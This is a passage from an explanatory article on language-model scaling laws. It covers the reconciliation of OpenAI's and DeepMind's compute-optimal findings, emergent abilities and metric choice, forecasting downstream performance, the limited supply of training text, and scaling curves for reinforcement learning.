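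OpenAI began training every model with a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose from near zero. At small compute budgets, the best amount of text was often less than that, but a model couldn't train well until the warmup ended. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of text, which made it look as if larger ones needed little more.

The final correction was mainly to the number of tokens per update. OpenAI used so many that a small model on a small budget finished after only a few hundred updates. Once Porian and colleagues tuned the number of tokens per update and the learning rate for each model size, they got DeepMind's result without lowering the learning rate during training. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run had improved the loss but changed the best split between model size and data only slightly.

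Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They rewrote DeepMind's formula to leave out the embedding parameters, as OpenAI had. They then used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering OpenAI's range of sizes, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on whether they used DeepMind's constants or Epoch AI's. So DeepMind's law looks like OpenAI's when one studies small models and counts their parameters as OpenAI did.

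The effect shrinks as models grow. In Pearce and Song's calculation, embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million total parameters, but a negligible part of a very large one. The true relationship is therefore a curve whose exponent approaches DeepMind's, and OpenAI had fitted a straight line to the curve's lower end. As a check, Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

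The same approach explains most of another apparent conflict, over how fast loss falls as compute (C) grows. In OpenAI's uncorrected fit, loss fell as C^(−0.057), while DeepMind's formula implies an exponent between −0.155 and −0.178 for the loss above the floor. Pearce and Song got about −0.07 from DeepMind's formula when they used OpenAI's way of counting and OpenAI's model sizes and assumed no floor.

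Pearce and Song treat the parameter count as the main cause and everything else as minor, while Porian and colleagues needed the warmup and tuning corrections to get from 0.70 to 0.50. They differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted figure of 0.73 and Porian and colleagues started from 0.88. Both studies found that learning-rate decay was not the main cause. Barkeshli and colleagues, using small models, also closed the gap without changing the schedule.

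A power law can fit the results closely even when its exponent is wrong. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, a power law explained more than 99% of the variation in best model size at every step, including the first, where the exponent was badly wrong.

### How precisely the optimum is known

Even with the right method, the optimum is hard to locate because the loss curve is nearly flat around it. At Chinchilla's budget, the refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for 70 billion parameters and 1.978 for 40 billion, although the larger model gets about 20 tokens per parameter and the smaller one about 60. A little noise in the measured losses can therefore move the apparent optimum a long way. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that at 10^26 operations or more, their data were consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The flatness also means that a moderate error in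 the split raises the loss only slightly.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that fitting parabolas to valleys, a method that Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have adopted, can give the wrong answer even on artificial losses with no noise. A parabola is symmetric, but the real valley is steeper on one side unless α and β are equal. With DeepMind's published constants, this mismatch made the predicted amount of text up to 5% too low at 10^24 operations, and the errors were larger when the researchers sampled a wider range of sizes.

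The choice of which models to train can cause larger errors. Researchers don't know the best size beforehand, so they may test mostly models that are too large or too small. If this imbalance changes from one budget to the next, it distorts the exponent, and the error grows as they extrapolate further. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this problem in the published curves of DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

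Czech and colleagues then recovered data from a figure in Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, much as Epoch AI had done with DeepMind's. Parabolas fitted to these data reproduced the exponent that Meta reported. When extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas gave an optimal amount of text about 60% larger than a direct fit of DeepMind's formula did. Following the parabolas would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% confidence interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million). When they removed the badly centred and nearly flat valleys, the two methods almost agreed.

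They recommend fitting the full formula and offer a simpler way to do it. For any given α and β, ordinary linear regression gives the best values of E, A and B, so a program has to search over two numbers instead of five. On noise-free artificial data, this method recovered all five constants almost exactly.

The formula is only an approximation. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a neural network to Epoch AI's recovered data, and its squared error on runs left out of the fitting was about half the formula's. They also fitted a separate data curve for each model size and found that β mostly varied between 0.3 and 0.6, which conflicts with the formula's assumption that text helps small and large models equally. But the neural network still gave nearly equal exponents for the best split, 0.48 for size and 0.50 for text, so DeepMind's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

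The best split between model size and data may depend on the training method. When Barkeshli and colleagues used a different rule for setting initial weights and learning rates in networks of different widths, the optimal model size grew as compute to the power of about 0.42, and the optimal amount of text as compute to the power of about 0.58. If that held at large scale, the best number of tokens per parameter would rise with compute. But the evidence, which they call preliminary, comes from networks with two or four layers.

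Such results are harder to check when researchers leave out how they got them. According to Czech and colleagues, a 2025 survey by Moeini and colleagues covered more than 50 scaling-law papers, and over half did not fully specify their fitting procedure.

### Training past the optimum

Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a lab also pays to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process a token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. It also needs less memory, so it can run on smaller machines. If a lab expects heavy use, it makes sense to train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal.

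According to the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would take around 30% more compute, but it would use 7 × 10^10 fewer operations for every token it processed later. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall once it had processed more than about 2.5 trillion tokens.

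A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text, because the size term alone would exceed Chinchilla's total loss above the floor. This limit holds only for DeepMind's data and training methods, since better ones change the formula's constants.

Meta's Llama 3 is a well-known example of a model trained on more data than the Chinchilla ratio prescribes. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, which is more than ten times the Chinchilla ratio. OLMo-7B, a smaller model with public training data, was trained at 17.5 times the ratio.

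The refitted formula suggests that Meta sacrificed little performance by making the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 smaller than the compute-optimal size, though this estimate is rough because Meta used different data and a different design. For the same training compute, the compute-optimal model would have had about 250 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.92. The 70-billion-parameter model has a predicted loss of 1.93 and costs less than a third as much to run.

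Overtraining was still normal in early 2026. Czech and colleagues report that developers typically overtrain small and medium-sized production models on purpose, while the largest model in a family is often still close to compute-optimal. Llama 3 fits this pattern. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and its training compute implies about 39 tokens per parameter. So scaling laws guide the most expensive runs most directly, while developers of smaller models also consider how much the models will be used. Compute-optimal training and overtraining both need far more text than GPT-3 did, and the supply of text is limited.

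Heavy overtraining can also reduce how much leaked test questions inflate a model's scores. Bordt and colleagues deliberately mixed test questions into the training text of small models. A model with 124 million parameters saw each question 12 times. When it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, it scored 18 percentage points higher on those questions than on unseen ones. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

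They found much the same in OLMo-7B. Adding test questions four times partway through its training raised its scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Chinchilla's extra text may therefore have contained more test material but also weakened the effect of each leaked passage.

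## Whether lower loss brings new abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over a large body of text, but a particular ability may affect very few of the tokens in it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a model learns to multiply and its loss on those answers falls from 3 to almost 0, its overall loss falls by only about 0.00003, too little to see on a scaling curve. A lab can therefore forecast the loss of its next model accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do.

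A model can improve without its test score rising. On a multiple-choice question, a model typically gets the point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, but training may make a tempting wrong option more likely along with the right one. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs on the Line* that intermediate steps like this comparison between options make it hard to predict accuracy directly from compute.

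### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near the level of random guessing over a wide range and then climbs well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the climb. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of examples from published results. The table gives the scale at which some of them appeared (LaMDA and PaLM are Google models).

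| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Maths word problems, with the reasoning written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

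The flat part of a performance curve can be misleading, as results on the Word in Context benchmark show. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it beat chance with about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

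Wei and colleagues did not think an ability always appears at the same scale. Chinchilla, for example, beat chance on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. In one study, training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at a much larger scale. But another team soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design.

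### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. According to their abstract, which *Emergence* (2025) quotes, "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent emergent abilities", while other metrics show smooth and predictable change.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

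| Accuracy per token | Chance of ten correct tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.15 from each row to the next. The step from 0.50 to 0.65 hardly changes the score, while the step from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it from 0.11 to 0.60. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. At an accuracy of 0.60 per token, the model gets about 6 answers in 1,000 right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test more often than not.

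This account fits the arithmetic results, since each extra digit is another chance to fail, and GPT-3 could do longer sums only at a larger scale. Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility. They found that loss on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-bench tasks fell with scale even among small models whose scores were flat. So the two sides agree that improvement can begin well before scores rise.

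The reply is less convincing for tests that require a single choice, because errors cannot compound there. Wei and colleagues found jumps on several such tests, including MMLU. Accuracy is still all-or-nothing on each question, however, which could explain the jumps. To check this, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, replaced accuracy with two continuous measures. It tested models at successive points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. The measures were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so that an even guess among four options scores 0.75 and a perfect answer scores 0. Both measures still improved abruptly once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain threshold.

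Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-bench and reported that most of its metrics showed no emergence. Their emergence score divides the total gain by the typical step between one model and the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this score can miss an obvious jump. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the cut-off Schaeffer and colleagues used. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric directly, they removed the jumps for three tasks in one model family. This showed that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all of them, and according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) they accepted that some might be real.

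All-or-nothing scoring is also the right choice for many purposes. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user sees a sudden jump even if the model's accuracy per token has improved smoothly. To predict the jump, a lab has to know how that accuracy will rise with compute. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their loss measurements did not let them predict the scale at which an ability would emerge.

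### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of both loss and ability. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's loss by fitting the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. C is training compute, and c is a floor on loss that the 2020 scaling laws had left out. OpenAI used no partial results from the GPT-4 run, and it measured loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate. However, OpenAI gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and withheld the model's size, so outsiders cannot compare the curve with those of other labs.

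To forecast ability, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, assuming that −log(pass rate) shrinks as a power of compute. In the ten-token example, the negative logarithm of the chance of success is exactly ten times the loss per token, and it falls from 2.23 to 0.51 as accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Taking the logarithm thus turns a score that seems to jump into a quantity that follows the loss. The match is looser for real programs, because a problem has many correct solutions.

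OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts before training ended, using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method succeeded, but it needs problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once, given many attempts. It therefore cannot handle the most troublesome kind of emergence, in which the smaller models never succeed and there is nothing to extrapolate.

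OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance was hard to predict. It did not report a forecast for this task, but earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### Inverse scaling

Hindsight Neglect is a task in which a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 loses $89 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the person happens to win. The prompt first gives solved examples in which the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so judging by the result alone would give the right answer to all of them. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse on this question than smaller ones.

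Researchers call such a decline inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest that Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran to find examples. They offered a $100,000 grand prize and smaller prizes, and asked entrants to plot the trend across GPT-3 models and explain why their task mattered. They worried that failures of large models could cause serious harm, and a failure that grows with scale would be especially concerning.

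Many of the declines reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested larger models on eleven tasks from the contest. On six of them, performance fell with scale and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, performance no longer declined steadily on any of the eleven tasks. GPT-4 later reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect. A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models can detect the misleading pattern but cannot yet identify the actual task.

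A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do worse than its predecessors on this task. It is also unsafe to assume that every decline will reverse, since performance on five of the eleven tasks had not become U-shaped without help from the prompt.

### How often tasks follow the loss

Emergence and inverse scaling would matter less to forecasters if they were rare. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that irregular scaling is common. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text. A task counted as predictable if its score closely followed the formula

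y = a·e^(cL) + b

where y is the score, L is the loss on text kept out of training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Plotted against e^(cL), the scores then lie on a straight line, which a lab can extend to larger models.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the others, scores improved suddenly, got worse, changed direction, were very noisy or showed no trend. Models improved on some of these tasks, but a sudden improvement counts as irregular because a line fitted to small models would miss it.

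Small changes in the set-up could alter the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of web text and other sources, by testing them on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did. The ranking probably reversed because RedPajama contains much more code. Training on it lowers a model's loss on code without making the model better at conversation.

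The details of the test also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre's team and another group had used, and three showed different trends in the two sets of results. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction as loss fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in the other group's. Gadre's team had offered fewer answer choices per question, among other differences. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the other group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the irregularity comes from the experiments and might disappear with better ones. Their evidence also comes from just two projects, which may share biases.

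### Models trained on the same data

Loss is a much better guide to ability when the models were trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine sets of test questions. The two losses were related by a power law. Changing the model's size, its training settings or even the type of network barely moved the curve, but changing the training text moved it substantially. Even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly.

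These results concern loss on the correct answers, which can improve steadily without any gain in accuracy. Mamba, a type of non-transformer network, never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but its losses fitted the curve as well there as on other tests.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly. They trained transformers with up to 134 million parameters, in two versions that differ in where the network rescales its internal values. On several easy tests, models with the same loss had similar accuracy, regardless of version. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence.

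The correspondence between loss and ability is compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks are predictable. It implies that two models with the same training data and the same loss will have similar abilities, but it doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has yet reached. A lab can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what the better one will be able to do. But the direct evidence on accuracy comes from small models and easy tests, and the correspondence doesn't hold when the training data change. This makes it less useful to a lab that is also improving its data, and to outsiders who don't know what data two models were trained on.

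### What a compute budget can achieve

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) took another approach, estimating how well a model can perform with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores on six tests for about 7,000 models, most of which had been trained further after pretraining. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th-percentile score at a given amount of compute. At 10^24 operations, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's budget, the attainable score was 83% for following instructions, 56% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% for difficult maths problems.

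They then fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The curves were also fairly accurate for some 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, except in maths. Taking compute into account improved accuracy only moderately. The average error in the share of new models below the limit was 2.2 percentage points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 for a limit that ignored compute.

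Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on the difficult maths problems rose from 3% to 94% between the beginning and end of their data. Even on MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable tests, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. A curve that holds for the next three months can therefore be badly out of date a few years later, as training methods improve.

The limit was also more regular than the results of individual models. Before any further training, models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. A lab can thus use the curves to estimate what good practice might achieve with its budget, but not to predict its own model's score.

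### Which forecasts are dependable

Labs can forecast loss within a model family more reliably than anything else, provided they keep the data and methods the same and tune their small models well. In a 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, separate fits to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters gave similar predictions near those sizes but diverged at larger scales, mainly because they gave different values for the lowest loss that scaling could reach. OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's loss shows what a well-resourced lab can do, but an outsider with a few small models should not expect the same accuracy.

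Average test scores are the next most dependable measure after loss. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores across their six tests, and only the first rose steadily with compute. Averaging over many tests probably captures much of that factor and partly cancels out the peculiarities of single tests. The average is less dependable than loss because it depends on the choice of tests and can rise with better training methods at the same compute.

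The accuracy of forecasts varies widely between tasks. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a model's later scores from its scores early in training and its probabilities for individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% less than that of the usual S-shaped curve. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the error was 0.5 points. On BoolQ it was 5.3, not much better than the 7.0 from always predicting the average past score. The S-shaped curves had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. A forecast for a single task is therefore trustworthy only if smaller models from the same family already show a clear trend on that task.

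The timing of a new ability is the hardest thing to predict. Du and colleagues could identify their loss thresholds only after models had crossed them, and OpenAI's method for coding problems works only if models already solve some of them. Even with a known threshold, a forecaster would have to predict when a lab will use the necessary compute and how much its methods will have improved by then. The maths scores show how quickly better methods can change the expected date.

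## Scarce text, reinforcement learning and the record from 2024 to 2026

Scaling laws predict what a lab would gain from more compute and more text. In 2024 and 2025 both seemed to be running short, and many commentators concluded that scaling had ended.

### The stock of public text

*Will We Run Out of Data?*, which Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI first published in 2022 and revised in 2024, estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, labs would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they overtrained their models.

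How soon the limit matters depends on how a lab splits its compute between model size and training tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 operations needs about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. At ten times that ratio, roughly what Meta used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the same compute would use about 180 trillion. A run at the Chinchilla ratio would not need the whole stock until it reached about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Scarcity therefore affects small models trained on many tokens per parameter before the largest models.

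A lab can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested this for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by training about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through a text lowered the loss almost as much as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less. In their fitted formula, U tokens read once and then repeated R times are worth

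U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

tokens of new text, where 15 is a rounded constant. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes about 10.5 times, and 40 passes about 15 times. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion already allows for some repetition, so a lab cannot multiply it by these figures.

Labs can also have a model write new training text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues compared more than 1,000 models in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training only on web text rephrased by a model worked no better than training on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Training only on textbook-style text written by a model gave notably worse results in many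 subjects. These results suggest that synthetic text can stretch the supply of human text, but they don't show that it can replace human text.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the shortage of chips

The claim that scaling had ended came more from disappointing products than from any measurement of the text supply. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article on the AI news site Transformer, traces the claim to headlines from the autumn of 2024 reporting that companies were getting too little from larger pretraining runs. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI itself considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

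GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and another increase of that size would have taken about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's pretraining used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-5 shows that larger training runs had stopped lowering the loss. People judged GPT-4.5 as a product, and OpenAI chose not to do a larger run for GPT-5.

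You thought OpenAI lacked the chips. He estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would occupy at least 200,000 of them. A cruder calculation starts from a leaked report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so using a hundred times GPT-4's compute in the same period would take more than 800,000 H100s. The second figure is much higher, but even 200,000 chips would have been a large share of OpenAI's supply for months. By one estimate, 44% of its compute went to serving users, and its researchers also needed chips for experiments.

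Construction also could not keep up with the old pace. Building a model with a hundred times the compute every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, and even doing so every three years requires nearly fivefold annual growth. A run of 10^27 operations was not expected until 2027.

Labs had found that reasoning training, which makes a model work through a problem before answering, gave gains comparable to those of a larger pretraining run at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was not dead and that labs would return to scaling it once the returns from reasoning training slowed. OpenAI's plans depended on that being true, but his argument is plausible, because a lab with a fixed number of chips should use them where they produce the most improvement.

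The best counterexample at the time was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. According to Transformer, xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed weaker training methods. If they were right, the extra scale had not made up for those methods.

### Compute spent after pretraining

In reinforcement learning for maths, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Suppose the model gets 4 of 16 attempts correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, the average reward is −0.5. Each correct attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are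 wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This training began on a small scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) on RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. From 3.75%, one tenfold increase brings RL to over a third of pretraining compute, and a second brings it to nearly four times as much. RL can therefore be a low-compute alternative to pretraining for only a generation or two. The Epoch AI researchers quoted by Transformer expected that RL could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year.

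A reasoning model also uses more compute every time it answers. A 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. If the model first writes 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 25 times as high.

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of the compute used for answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A thousandfold increase in answering compute therefore added 19 percentage points, which is not worthwhile for everyday questions but may be for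 a hard problem that someone needs solved.

### A scaling curve for reinforcement learning

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, and researchers elsewhere had no established way to forecast the results of a reinforcement learning run. Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for one.

They worked mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 maths problems, of which they kept 1,000 out of training. After every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 1,000 problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average pass rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

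R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach if it continued forever. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B is the steepness, and a higher value means the pass rate rises from R₀ toward A over a narrower range of compute.

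The table shows an invented run with a starting value of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. The last column gives the power law that has the same ceiling and matches the curve late in training.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, S-shaped curve | Pass rate, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | −1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.576 | 0.575 |
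| 16,000 | 0.594 | 0.594 |

The two curves agree near the run's ceiling. Early on, the power law gives impossible values because it has no lower limit. Fitting it to a whole run therefore means bending it to suit the early points, which distorts the estimate of the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues saw this in their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem. When they left out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the pass rate did level off near 0.65. The second half of the run closely followed the curve they had fitted to the first half. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

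These forecasts extrapolate much less far than those for pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, while Khatri and colleagues extended each curve by a factor of two or three in compute, within a single run. They also had to find a stable recipe first, because their initial method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's solutions ran past the length limit. Three repeats of the final recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

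The RL curve levels off much sooner than a pretraining curve. The final recipe has a steepness of about 2, which means that ten times more compute late in a run removes about 99% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. In DeepMind's formula for pretraining, ten times more compute removes only about a third of the loss above the floor. An RL run can therefore achieve most of its possible gains within a few tenfold increases in compute, while pretraining keeps giving small gains over many.

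However, the RL ceiling is specific to one model, one set of problems and one method. In one comparison, just using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer solutions and larger batches of problems also raised it, but both slowed progress at first, so a lab that chose between methods by their early results would have rejected them. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

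Model size also mattered. Llama 4 Scout beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. This is evidence against the idea that RL can replace pretraining, since a lab that has exhausted the gains from RL on one model can get more by starting from a better one.

### Does the curve hold on other tasks?

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested such forecasts on other subjects as well (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, October 2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, once on maths alone and once on maths and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

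They compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths and the average over all tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

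A close fit is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which RL mainly changes how often a language model picks each of its problem-solving strategies. Over a limited range of training, both the S-shaped curve and the straight line approximate that process with an error below 1%, so data from early training can't show which will hold later.

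Their theory also bears on whether RL teaches new abilities or brings out those a model already has. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. A model may therefore be able to solve many problems that it usually fails. In several maths tests, RL made the model more consistent but less varied, raising its score for a single attempt but lowering the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

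The result was different on BoxNet, a planning task the original model almost always failed. Training on maths raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the model used before and after RL on 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts can easily miss a rare strategy, so this doesn't prove that RL created new ones. The results suggest that RL depends heavily on what pretraining provides but can make a rare ability useful.

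### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published evidence about pretraining. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, using log-perplexity as another name for loss. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot kept out of training.

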